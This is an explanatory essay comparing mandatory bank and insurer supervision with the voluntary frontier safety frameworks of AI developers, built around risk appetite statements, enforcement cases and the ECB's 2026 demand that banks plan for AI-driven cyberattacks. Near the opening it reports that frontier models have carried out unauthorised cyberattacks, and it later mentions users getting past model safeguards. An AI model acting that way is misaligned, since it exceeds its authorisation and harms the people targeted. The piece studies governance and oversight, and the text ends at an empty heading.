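# Mandatory supervision versus voluntary self-governance in frontier AI risk management

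## What is being compared, and what would count as an answer?

In most countries, banks and insurers work under prudential supervision, meaning that a public authority continually checks whether they run their businesses safely. Its examiners read a firm's internal reports, question its managers and can order changes. Frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have mostly written their own policies on severe risk and judged their own compliance. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

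Whether that arrangement should last is now a practical question in the United States. Frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with AI rules on their agenda, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an AP news report. Finance is a natural comparison because banks routinely put in writing how much risk they will accept, report against that limit and let outsiders check. The comparison helps only if supervision produces those habits, and banks might have formed them anyway. Even if it does, supervision might work in banking for reasons that don't apply to AI companies.

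### Rules, supervision and enforcement

The word "regulation" often covers three different activities. One is setting rules, the standing requirements that the law places on every firm of a given kind. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the economic research, lists the main ones for banks: who may own a bank, what business it may do, and how much capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses) and liquidity (cash and assets it can sell quickly) it must hold.

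In supervision, examiners continuously judge a particular firm, including on matters that no rule mentions. They read internal documents, talk to auditors, risk managers and directors, and check samples of transactions. An article on the economics site VoxEU distinguishes supervision from rules by the kind of information each can use. Rules can use only "hard" facts, such as a capital ratio, while examiners can also use "soft" ones, such as whether managers sideline the risk department in important decisions. An examiner who discovers a weakness writes a supervisory finding, a demand that the firm correct it. US bank regulators call the common form a "matter requiring attention", or MRA, and keep it confidential.

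Enforcement means orders and penalties with legal force. US bank examiners had little of it for a long time. The Harvard law professor Tarullo (2026) recounts in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that the federal authority that chartered national banks could close a bank for breaking the statute, but often did nothing because closure was so drastic. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and civil fines in 1978. Today a bank that neglects an MRA may face a public order, a limit on its growth or a fine.

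Tarullo notes that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, yet banks usually act on it. Supervision is mandatory mainly in the sense that a bank cannot opt out of examination, though it can in principle argue with its examiner. An AI statute can contain rules and penalties without creating this kind of supervision. For example, a law might require a developer to publish a safety policy and fine it for false statements, but the developer is not supervised under that law unless an authority also sends people to inspect its operations. Evidence that bank examiners change what banks do would be weak evidence for a law without such inspections.

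### The practices in finance

A risk appetite statement is a board-approved document saying how much of each kind of risk a firm will accept, in numbers where possible. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, set the common definitions after the 2008 crisis. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) calls for measures tied to quantities such as earnings, capital and liquidity, which the firm then divides into risk limits, numbers that a business unit may not exceed without escalation.

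For example, a bank's board might decide that the bank should lose no more than a tenth of its capital in a severe recession. Managers would use that limit to work out how much the commercial property unit may lend. They would also track a key risk indicator, a quantity that shows whether a risk is approaching its limit, such as the share of property borrowers who have fallen behind on payments.

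Reporting is the second practice. Business units report to senior management and the board, and the firm reports to its supervisor. The Financial Stability Board expects supervisors to discuss any breach of a limit, and any change to the framework, with the firm. Insurers must also give their supervisor a yearly review of their risks and capital, called the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA).

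The remaining practice is control with independent checks, which many firms organise as three lines of defence. The units that take risk manage it day to day, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal audit examines the work of both.

### What AI developers have instead

The nearest counterpart at an AI company is a frontier safety framework, the developer's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

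The idea goes back to 2023 and to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making one, the developer would need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, before it could safely build the model. It would also need monitoring and restrictions on use before releasing the model. A developer without those protections would have to wait until it had them. METR wanted each policy to name its limits, protections, testing procedures and planned response, and to give outsiders a way to verify that the company followed it.

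Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the policy's most notable feature was a commitment to pause whenever its ability to scale up models exceeded its safety procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. According to the UK government, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development.

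Looking back on its own policy, Anthropic (2026) gave several motives for writing it without a law that required it. The company wanted to force its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for a launch, and it hoped that competitors would copy the policy. It also expected the policy's thresholds to create agreement about risks and make it easier for governments to act on dangers that one company could not handle alone.

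The voluntary approach did not start out as a rival to legislation. METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It revised that passage a month after publication, when readers worried that the original suggested otherwise.

### Two causal questions, each at three levels

The first question is whether supervision produces the practices seen in finance. The second is whether comparable mandatory rules would change how frontier AI developers manage risk. Evidence that supervision works in finance would not settle the second question, since the same pressure can work on one industry and fail on another. Mandatory rules could also change what AI developers do even if supervision is not the cause of good practice in finance. If banks keep good controls because their lenders insist on them, and AI developers have no such lenders,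 legal compulsion could matter more for AI than for banks.

The answer to either question can also depend on what one measures: whether a practice exists on paper, whether it governs decisions, or whether it lowers risk.

The existence of a framework is the easiest thing to check, because anyone can read a published document, and the largest AI developers already do fairly well on this test. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, as METR quotes it. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy by the research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for that law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A statute passed later cannot explain why a company had a framework in 2023, though it might deserve credit if the company now follows that framework more closely.

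A document governs a decision only if it leads the firm to do something it would otherwise not have done. The Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors test for this by asking a firm's board how the risk appetite affected actual decisions, and by reading strategy papers and board reports alongside the risk appetite statement. Financial firms do not always use the frameworks they have. PwC's *Risk Appetite Framework* (2017), which draws on an industry survey, found practice "markedly divergent" in how firms linked their frameworks to other business processes.

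For an AI developer, the evidence would be that it delayed a launch because of a threshold, or built a safeguard because its framework called for one. Anthropic, for example, says it developed filters to block dangerous biological and chemical content in order to meet its own standard, and activated that set of safeguards in May 2025. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from the company itself. The company also describes the cost as reasonable, so the example doesn't show what it would do if compliance were ruinous.

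A developer can also rewrite the limit. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Revising a limit doesn't prove bad faith, and bank boards also revise their risk appetite. But a bank is supposed to discuss the change with a supervisor who can object.

It is much harder to establish whether any of this lowers risk. Tarullo notes that an environmental agency can measure what leaves a chimney, but no authority can measure a bank's probability of failure, so no one could monitor a rule that capped it at 1 percent. Bank regulators have to use stand-ins such as capital and liquidity, which can mislead. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic all failed in spring 2023 after mostly complying with the applicable rules.

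Researchers on banking can count failures and loan losses across many banks and years, but no such record exists for the catastrophes that frontier frameworks address. The substitute measures are also weak. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing does not show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies finish after more powerful models have come out. For some time, a claim that a law has made AI development safer will have to rest on indirect signs, such as how often users get past a safeguard or how hard it would be to steal a model.

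### The missing comparison

The effect of supervision on a bank is the difference between what the bank does and what it would have done in the same year without a supervisor. Nobody can observe the unsupervised bank, and AI developers are an imperfect substitute for it, even though they are large, sophisticated and largely unsupervised. The gap between a bank and an AI developer includes both the effect of supervision and any difference that would remain if nobody supervised either of them.

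The remaining difference could be large. Banks run on borrowed money. A bank with $8 of capital for every $100 of assets is insolvent once those assets lose 8 percent of their value, so its owners and uninsured lenders have a reason to want its risks measured. Credit-rating agencies grade many banks and insurers, and a downgrade can raise a firm's borrowing costs. A life insurer promises payments decades ahead and cannot set a price without estimating them. Banks and insurers also have long records of defaults, deaths or storms from which to calculate risk, while an AI developer would have almost no data from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. This difference in data alone might explain why banks' limits are numerical while, as METR observes, few developers' frameworks rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

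Deposit insurance could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Tarullo explains that insured depositors have little reason to worry about losses, so they may go on funding a bank that takes excessive risks. Without a supervisor, an insured bank might be more reckless than an ordinary company, in which case a simple comparison with AI developers would understate what supervision achieves. But insurance only partly explains supervision. Hirtle and Kovner point out that federal bank supervision in the United States predates federal deposit insurance, which began in 1933, and that the economic case for supervision rests more broadly on the damage a failing bank does to others.

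Comparing banks with other banks removes some of these problems but creates others. Congress has often created supervisory duties after a wave of failures, so a bank that tightened its controls in those years may have been responding to its examiners or to fear caused by the failures. Authorities also assign permanent teams to the largest banks, so comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks partly means comparing large banks with small ones. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the intensity of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the bank's condition.

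It may also be impossible to divide credit cleanly between supervision and self-governance. Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes supervision as joint participation by public and private actors in managing financial risk. If a bank's risk officers draft a limit and an examiner then pushes them to tighten it, the limit is the work of both.

### How a voluntary promise can bind

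An AI developer without a supervisor still has reason to keep its published commitments, because it can lose the trust of employees, customers and officials if it breaks them. When Anthropic loosened its release commitments in February 2026, the commentator thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. The harm to reputation was evidently real, but it did not stop Anthropic from making the change.

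Private law offers a stronger basis for enforcement, at least in principle. A corporate customer could write the developer's framework into its purchase contract, and an investor could make compliance a condition of funding. Consumer-protection law generally forbids companies to mislead their customers, so a developer that advertised a safeguard it did not have could face a claim. But these routes hold a company only to the words it chose, and a court can enforce little in a framework full of phrases like "we aim to" and "where appropriate".

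The government's power to impose something worse can also push developers to accept voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary federal review before release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in the same month his administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, and lifted them by the end of June. Any developer considering the voluntary request could see what the alternative might be. The White House accord that six technology chiefs signed in September was also voluntary, but the signatories now face a Congress whose new majorities are, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), eager to investigate AI companies.

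Developers' good conduct in late 2026 may be partly a response to laws they expect, in which case it would overstate what self-governance achieves when no law is in prospect. And if companies improve their practices before a statute takes effect, comparing the years before and after it will understate the statute's effect.

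## How do supervisors get banks and insurers to set and follow a risk appetite?

Like frontier AI developers, banks usually set their own risk limits, such as how much they may lose when interest rates rise or how much they may lend to property developers. The supervisor expects a bank to choose these limits, checks whether they make sense, and then monitors whether the bank keeps to them. The documents behind this process range from statutes to statements of informal expectations, and the consequences of ignoring one depend partly on which kind it is.

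### The texts and their legal force

The Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles on risk appetite are only an expectation, because the Board has no power over any bank and each country's authorities decide how to apply what it publishes. The Board wrote the principles mainly for firms whose failure would threaten the whole financial system, after finding in 2011 that few had a risk appetite framework that worked.

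The principles distinguish between a firm's risk capacity, risk appetite and risk profile. Risk capacity is the most risk the firm could take without breaching its capital or liquidity requirements or its obligations to customers. Risk appetite is the smaller amount it chooses to take, and risk profile is the amount it is taking today. The chief risk officer independently monitors the limits derived from the appetite and must promptly tell the board and chief executive about any breach that could push the firm past its appetite. The chief executive sets a policy for telling the supervisor about serious breaches. The principles also warn firms against simply copying their competitors' limits or the regulatory minimum, and they advise supervisors to read board minutes for signs that directors "rubber stamp" managers' proposals.

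In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, turned similar ideas into an enforceable guideline. It began communicating "heightened expectations" informally to large banks in 2010 and formalised them in 2014, citing the Financial Stability Board's principles in a footnote (OCC, 2014). The guideline was written for banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in December 2025 the OCC proposed exempting most of them.

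The guidelines mostly use the word "should", but the OCC can enforce them. Section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act allows the agency to set safety standards as either regulations or guidelines (OCC, 2025). It must demand a compliance plan from a bank that fails to meet such a regulation, and may demand one from a bank that fails to meet a guideline. A bank that then doesn't produce an acceptable plan, or doesn't carry it out, faces a binding order, which can limit its growth or require it to hold more capital.

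The text printed by the OCC (2023) is much more specific than the international principles. Under it, a covered bank's risk appetite statement should include quantitative limits that address earnings, capital and liquidity. The bank should set these limits low enough that managers and directors start reducing risk before any of the three is in danger. The board or its risk committee should review the statement at least annually. Business units should report on their limits to the independent risk function at least quarterly, and that function should report to the board at least as often.

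The bank needs a written procedure that ranks breaches by severity and determines when to tell the board, internal audit and the OCC. It must describe in writing how it will resolve a breach, and those responsible must face consequences that grow with the size and frequency of breaches. To protect the people who do the checking, the guidelines require the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, and no executive from a revenue-earning unit may oversee the risk function. According to The Art of Service's *OCC Heightened Standards (12 CFR Part 30, Appendix D)* (2026), a compliance vendor's summary, an amended version took effect on 9 June 2026 and still covers the risk appetite statement, limits and breaches.

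The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee that includes at least one person with experience managing risk at a large, complex firm. The Federal Reserve's rule implementing the act requires them to appoint a chief risk officer. That officer must report to both the committee and the chief executive, so that the chief executive cannot filter everything the directors hear about risk.

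Pillar 2 is part of the international capital standards written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors. Pillar 1 sets minimum capital by formula for risks such as loan defaults. Under Pillar 2, each bank estimates how much capital it needs for all its risks, including those the formula leaves out, and the supervisor reviews the estimate and can require more. Basel standards have no legal force of their own, but the EU has written Pillar 2 into law, so the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest eurozone banks, can set a binding capital requirement for an individual bank.

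Insurers in the EU and the United States have a comparable legal duty to conduct an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, requires every insurer to assess its overall solvency needs based on its risk profile, approved risk tolerance limits and business strategy. The insurer must also check whether its risks differ from those assumed in the standard capital formula. The ORSA does not determine the capital requirement, but the supervisor can impose a capital add-on if it concludes that the formula seriously misjudges the insurer's actual risks.

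US states regulate insurance, and they have adopted versions of a 2012 model act from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state regulators. Under the act, an insurer gives its main state regulator a summary of how it manages risk, including its risk appetite and limits. The summary also includes estimates of the insurer's exposures in normal and stressed conditions and of the capital it would need over the coming years. The model act exempts an insurer with less than $500 million in annual premiums if its group's premiums are less than $1 billion.

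### From the quarterly return to the order

These texts would have little effect if nobody checked whether firms followed them. For a US bank, checking starts with the Call Report, a quarterly return listing its loans, deposits, securities and income in a standard format. Supervisors compare the figures with those of similar banks and look for unusual changes, such as fast growth in one type of loan.

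Federal law also requires a full on-site examination at least every twelve months, or every eighteen for small banks in good condition. To test whether the board's risk appetite statement governs decisions, an examiner can trace one limit from the statement down to the unit that is supposed to follow it. She can then recalculate the reported exposure from the underlying records and check the minutes to see what the directors did the last time it went over the limit.

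The examination ends in a rating. US examiners score a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall score. A poor score can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance and stop it from making acquisitions. The ECB scores banks from 1 to 4. In its 2026 review of 108 large banks, the average score was 2.5 and 86 percent kept the same overall score as in 2025, according to the newswire report *EZB* (Bentzien, 2026).

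In a matter requiring attention (MRA), the OCC, a US bank regulator, describes the concern, its cause, its likely consequence and the correction examiners want, along with management's commitment to make it by a certain date. The board is responsible for ensuring that managers make the correction, and internal audit usually tests it before examiners close the finding. In 2026, US agencies changed the grounds for issuing findings.

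When a weakness leads to a formal order, the process can take years. *Fed Ends Enforcement Actions Against Three Bank Firms* (STL.News, 2026) gives the dates for United Texas Bank in Dallas. A review as of May 2023 found significant deficiencies in the bank's board oversight and anti-money-laundering controls. The Federal Reserve and the state regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in August 2024, and the Federal Reserve lifted its action in September 2026. A supervisor also has less leverage if the bank can choose another one. Before the action was lifted, United Texas applied to switch to a national charter, which would make the OCC its supervisor. The Federal Reserve's board allowed this over the objection of one governor, Michael Barr, who pointed to a provision of Dodd-Frank meant to stop banks from changing supervisors while under scrutiny.

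Supervisors can also make a risk more expensive. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. A capital add-on of one percentage point means that the bank's owners must fund another $1 billion of its assets with their own money instead of borrowed money. The bank can avoid some of the cost by taking less risk, and it can improve its controls to persuade the supervisor to remove the add-on.

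In the 2026 review, the ECB set binding extra leverage requirements for 14 banks and gave another five non-binding guidance. Leverage requirements limit a bank's total borrowing regardless of how risky its assets are. The ECB also imposed new "qualitative measures", its term for demands to fix a weakness, on 78 banks. Reuters' *EZB* (2026) reports that the number of such measures fell by about half from the previous year. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, said the ECB follows up more intensely as deficiencies become more serious.

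For insurers, the law sets out much of the later escalation. Under the US states' risk-based capital rules, an insurer whose capital falls to twice a defined control level must give its regulator a recovery plan. At one and a half times that level, the regulator must examine the insurer and can order corrections. At the control level itself, the regulator may take over the company, and at 70 percent of that level it must. Under Solvency II, an insurer that falls below its main capital requirement has two months to submit a recovery plan and normally six months to restore its capital. Bank supervisors also have some automatic triggers for low capital, but a weak risk function doesn't set them off, so examiners have to decide how forcefully to respond.

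### Why most of this is confidential

The public sees only a small part of this process. In the United States, examination reports, ratings and MRAs belong to the supervisor, and a bank may not publish them without permission. The model act on ORSAs also protects insurers' summaries from public-records requests and subpoenas. Formal enforcement orders against banks, however, are normally public. The ECB publishes its banks' individual Pillar 2 capital requirements and statistics for the sector, but keeps each bank's score confidential.

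Supervisors keep their findings about a bank confidential mainly to avoid causing a run. Depositors who learned that examiners doubted a bank's liquidity might withdraw their money, and the withdrawals could cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. Secrecy also makes managers more willing to hand over unflattering documents, because they know competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't read them. And it gives a bank a reason to fix a problem early, since a private finding can turn into a public order.

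Outsiders can't easily judge the supervisors. A researcher who has only the public orders sees the cases in which private methods failed or the problem was serious from the start. She doesn't see the findings that banks fixed within the year, or those that examiners should have written but didn't.

### A worked example: a limit on interest-rate losses

All the numbers in this example are invented. A US national bank has $250 billion of assets and $20 billion of capital. It holds $40 billion of fixed-rate bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds pay more. On average, the bonds lose 3.5 percent of their value for each percentage point rise in rates. A sudden rise of two points would cost the bank $40 billion × 3.5% × 2 = $2.8 billion.

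Deposits offset part of this loss. If many customers leave their money in accounts that pay little interest, that funding becomes more valuable to the bank as market rates rise. The bank estimates the gain at $1.2 billion, which leaves a net loss of $1.6 billion, or 8 percent of its capital.

The board decides that the bank should never stand to lose more than 12 percent of its capital, or $2.4 billion, from a two-point rise in interest rates. That sentence goes into the risk appetite statement. The treasury department, which manages the bonds, receives the $2.4 billion as its risk limit. The key risk indicator is the estimated net loss from such a rise. The risk function recalculates it every week, and the warning level is $2 billion.

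In March the treasury department buys another $5 billion of long-dated bonds because they pay more. These bonds lose 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise, so they add $0.6 billion to the potential loss from a two-point rise and take the indicator past the warning level. The treasurer explains that the position is temporary, and nobody acts. By June, customers have moved a lot of money into savings accounts whose rates follow the market, so the risk function cuts its estimate of the deposit gain to $0.8 billion. This puts the bank over its limit, even though it bought nothing that month.

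| Invented figures, $ billion | Loss on bonds | Gain on deposits | Net loss | Share of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 8% |
| March, after the bond purchase | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 11% |
| June, after customers move deposits | 3.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 13% |
| July, after the hedge | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 9% |

The head of treasury must now report the breach to the chief risk officer, who tells the chief executive and the board's risk committee the same day. Under its procedure, the bank also reports any breach of a board limit to the OCC. Treasury proposes a hedge, a contract under which the bank pays a fixed interest rate on $10 billion and receives a rate that moves with the market. The contract would gain about $0.8 billion if rates rose by two points. The committee approves the hedge and asks why nobody responded to the warning in March. The bank sends the board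 and the OCC a written report covering the cause of the breach, the hedge and the date the bank returned below its limit.

The bank has broken no law. US rules set no ceiling on this kind of loss, and under the Basel Committee's international standard, a bank is singled out for attention only when the loss exceeds 15 percent of its core capital. Still, when the examiner compares the deposit estimate with customers' actual behaviour, she discovers that the bank had not tested the estimate for two years, although every weekly figure depended on it. She also finds that the procedure doesn't require anyone to act at the warning level.

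Her MRA gives the bank 90 days to retest the estimate and to write down who must act on a warning and how quickly. Internal audit has to confirm that both changes work before she closes the finding. If she returned the following year and found the same problems, she could lower the bank's management rating or recommend an order.

The board had the authority to raise the limit to 14 percent in June instead, which would have ended the breach. But the examiner would probably have asked why the bank was better able to bear the loss than in January. If the only answer was that the old limit had become inconvenient, she would have had good reason to write a harsher finding.

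### Wells Fargo: a limit on growth

In the best-known use of supervisory power over a large US bank, the Federal Reserve prohibited Wells Fargo in February 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened possibly millions of accounts that customers hadn't authorised. The bank agreed to the cap in a consent order, which also required it to submit plans within 60 days for better board oversight and risk management. The Federal Reserve would lift the cap only after the bank had put those plans into practice and passed an outside review.

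The cap on Wells Fargo's assets lasted until June 2025. Over roughly the same period, JPMorgan Chase, the bank's largest competitor, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to $4 trillion. Wells Fargo might not have grown as much without the cap, and JPMorgan's total includes a failed bank it bought in 2023. But the cap forced Wells Fargo to give up some profitable lending and deposits.

A bank pays a fine once and can compare it with the cost of fixing the problem, but a growth cap costs the bank more each year until it satisfies its supervisor, so delaying the repairs doesn't save money. The cap also affects every part of the bank that wants to expand, including those that did nothing wrong. Even so, the repairs took more than seven years. Supervisors can evidently get a bank's leaders to treat risk management as urgent without being able to make a firm of that size change quickly.

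### Citigroup: a repair bill larger than the fine

Citigroup's case is closer to the subject of risk appetite because supervisors objected to the controls themselves. In October 2020 the OCC fined Citibank $400 million, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered the group to repair its risk management, internal controls and data quality. The OCC's announcement of the fine described long-standing failures. Portfolio's *Hat év vesszőfutásának vethet véget a Citigroup* (2026), a Hungarian news report, traces the action to Citi's accidental payment of $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics company Revlon in 2020, but that can't be the whole explanation.

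A bank can't tell whether it is within its limits if it can't add up its exposures correctly. The heightened standards therefore call for systems that can gather risk data and report it to the board and the OCC even in a crisis. Citi has found this hard to achieve, and the OCC penalised it again in 2024 for falling behind. According to Portfolio, there was a short delay in summer 2026 when the bank's internal auditors rejected one version of the evidence that it could trace aggregated account figures back to their source.

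Citi spent $3.3 billion in 2025 on what it calls its transformation, according to Bautzer and Anand's Reuters article, *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis*. That is more than eight times the original fine, though some of the money probably went on technology that Citi would have needed anyway. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, estimates that the bank has completed about 90 percent of the required work, but Citi can be released only if the OCC and the Federal Reserve agree, which includes a vote of the Federal Reserve's board. In October 2026 Citi was still preparing an internal audit report thorough enough to avoid delays in their approval.

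The orders also restrict Citi in less formal ways. Portfolio reports that supervisors examine moves to expand its wealth-management and retail businesses, such as opening branches or buying another wealth manager, much more strictly than usual, although the orders don't formally prohibit them. Supervisors who must approve a bank's plans, or can delay them, can put pressure on the bank without threatening another fine.

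### The ECB's deadline on AI-driven attacks

The ECB's most recent intervention shows how supervisors can act on a new risk before anyone passes a law about it. On 7 July 2026 Buch wrote to the chief executives of the 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, and told them to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats (Euronews, *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats*, 2026). According to *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026), the demand also covered the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. AI models could now find software weaknesses and write working attacks much faster than before, so banks would have less time to repair their systems.

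In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told each bank to submit a plan by 31 October listing the actions it would take, the resources and people responsible for them, and a timetable. The plans had to cover faster repair of software flaws, better detection of intruders, checks on outside technology suppliers, and longer-term work such as replacing obsolete systems. Buch also wanted banks to review their risk appetite frameworks and update the metrics and thresholds in them, including those for how often they install security fixes. For example, a bank that had tolerated a month's delay in fixing a serious flaw would have to decide whether that delay was still acceptable.

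The letter specifies no penalty. It is backed by the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which already requires banks to manage technology risk, and by the ECB's general powers over the banks it supervises. InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026), a Greek report, notes that the ECB had no plans to punish non-compliance but could use the submissions to compare banks and intervene where it found gaps. Each plan goes to the team that supervises the bank all year, which discusses it with the bank and monitors progress. The same team helps determine the bank's rating and capital requirement, which gives the bank a reason to submit a good plan.

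In return, the ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider adjusting inspections so that banks' technical staff had time for the new work. This kind of bargaining is easier for a supervisor that knows what else it has asked a bank to do.

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called the ECB's warning sensible but said of his own approach, "It's not about issuing edicts", as quoted in CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. He preferred to bring banks and supervisors together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. At the Federal Reserve, the vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, argued for lighter oversight of lower-risk uses of AI. All three authorities supervise banks, so having a supervisor doesn't determine how much that supervisor will demand.

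In the ECB's 2026 review, examiners found deficiencies in cybersecurity, management of outside suppliers or technology controls at 92 percent of banks. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. In July Buch had also told banks to promptly address technology findings left open from earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. Examiners were evidently finding weaknesses faster than banks were fixing them, although a deficiency can be minor and the standard rises as attackers improve.

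On 1 December Buch told the European Parliament that the ECB would examine the banks' plans and then share good practices with them (Canepa and Lauer, 2026, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). The demand prompted planning at the eurozone's largest banks within four months, but it is too early to know whether the planning has made them harder to attack.

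## Would banks and insurers have built these controls without supervisors?

When the ECB told banks in July 2026 to plan for AI-driven attacks, the banks already employed security teams and had their own reasons to fear a break-in. They would have done some of that planning without the ECB's letter. Banks might also have adopted risk limits, board risk committees and internal audit on their own, because a bank that ignores its risks can lose its owners' money even without supervision. Useful evidence therefore includes what banks did before anyone required these practices, and how firms behaved when they had no prudential supervisor or could choose whether to have one.

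### What banks invented for themselves

Banks developed the best-known tools for quantifying risk. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $20 million at 99 percent confidence, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, which is two or three days a year. J.P. Morgan developed its version around 1990 because its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a short report every afternoon on how much the bank could lose across all its markets by the next day. In 1994 the bank published its method as RiskMetrics, which helped other firms adopt it.

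From the late 1970s, Bankers Trust compared its businesses using economic capital, a bank's own estimate of the capital it needs to survive losses of a chosen severity. Suppose a lending unit earns $12 million a year and needs $100 million of economic capital, while a trading unit earns $15 million and needs $200 million. The trading unit earns more in total, but its return on that capital is only 7.5 percent, compared with 12 percent for the lending unit. A bank that knows this can gain by shifting funds towards lending, even if no supervisor sees the calculation.

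In 1996 the Basel Committee built on the banks' work by allowing them to use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses, provided that supervisors approved the models. The capital had to be at least three times the ten-day VaR. Banks also needed an independent risk unit and had to check their VaR figures against the gains and losses that followed. The standard formula often required more capital, so banks had a financial reason to use VaR and accept the conditions.

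Managers learned a lot from these tools about ordinary days and much less about a crisis. A 99 percent VaR does not measure how large the loss will be on the worst day in a hundred, and banks usually estimated it from a few years of recent prices. In early 2007, that data covered a period when American house prices had mostly risen.

### Boards that had not decided how much was too much

Before 2008, many boards had not seriously decided how much risk to accept, which is a separate task from measuring it. The evidence comes from the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of the authorities that oversee the world's largest financial firms. In late 2008 it asked twenty firms to compare their practices with recommendations that industry bodies and supervisors had published that year. The firms said they fully or partly followed most of the recommendations. After reviewing the answers and interviewing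 fifteen of the firms, the supervisors concluded that the self-assessments were too positive overall.

The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) lists weaknesses that contributed to the crisis or came to light in it. Some boards failed to "establish, measure, and adhere to" an acceptable level of risk, and firms had given risk-takers status and influence at the expense of the people meant to check them. The supervisors also found little evidence that boards received definitive information comparing the firm's actual risks with its risk appetite.

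Most of these firms had been supervised for decades, so supervision as practised before 2008 had not been enough to give them a working risk appetite. This counts against supervisors, though perhaps only to a limited extent, because detailed official expectations about risk appetite mostly came after the crisis, and firms are unlikely to give examiners documents they haven't asked for.

A few firms had built such controls on their own. *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010), a second report by the Senior Supervisors Group, describes two of them, drawing on interviews with directors and executives at fourteen global institutions. One firm's risk appetite statement required the board and senior managers to understand every risk the firm took. It left a profitable business because it didn't understand the risk well enough, and that business later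 caused large losses at other firms. Another halved the subprime assets in its "warehouse", where firms keep loans before packaging them for sale, because it had a principle of shrinking activities outside its main business.

These accounts are good evidence that a risk appetite can govern a costly decision before any rule requires one. But the firms gave them about themselves, after the crisis had proved them right. A firm that left a business which then did well would have had less reason to mention it. Some of the fourteen firms, usually those with less developed frameworks, couldn't name any decision their framework had influenced.

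Most of the fourteen firms had a risk appetite statement by the time of the interviews, but more than half said it had been in effect for a year or less. Those firms had adopted or replaced their statements in about 2009 or 2010. By then, competitors had collapsed, lenders had become nervous, and supervisors had started asking about risk appetite. Any of these could explain the new statements, and the timing does not favor one over the others.

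### Ahead of the guidance, though perhaps not of the examiners

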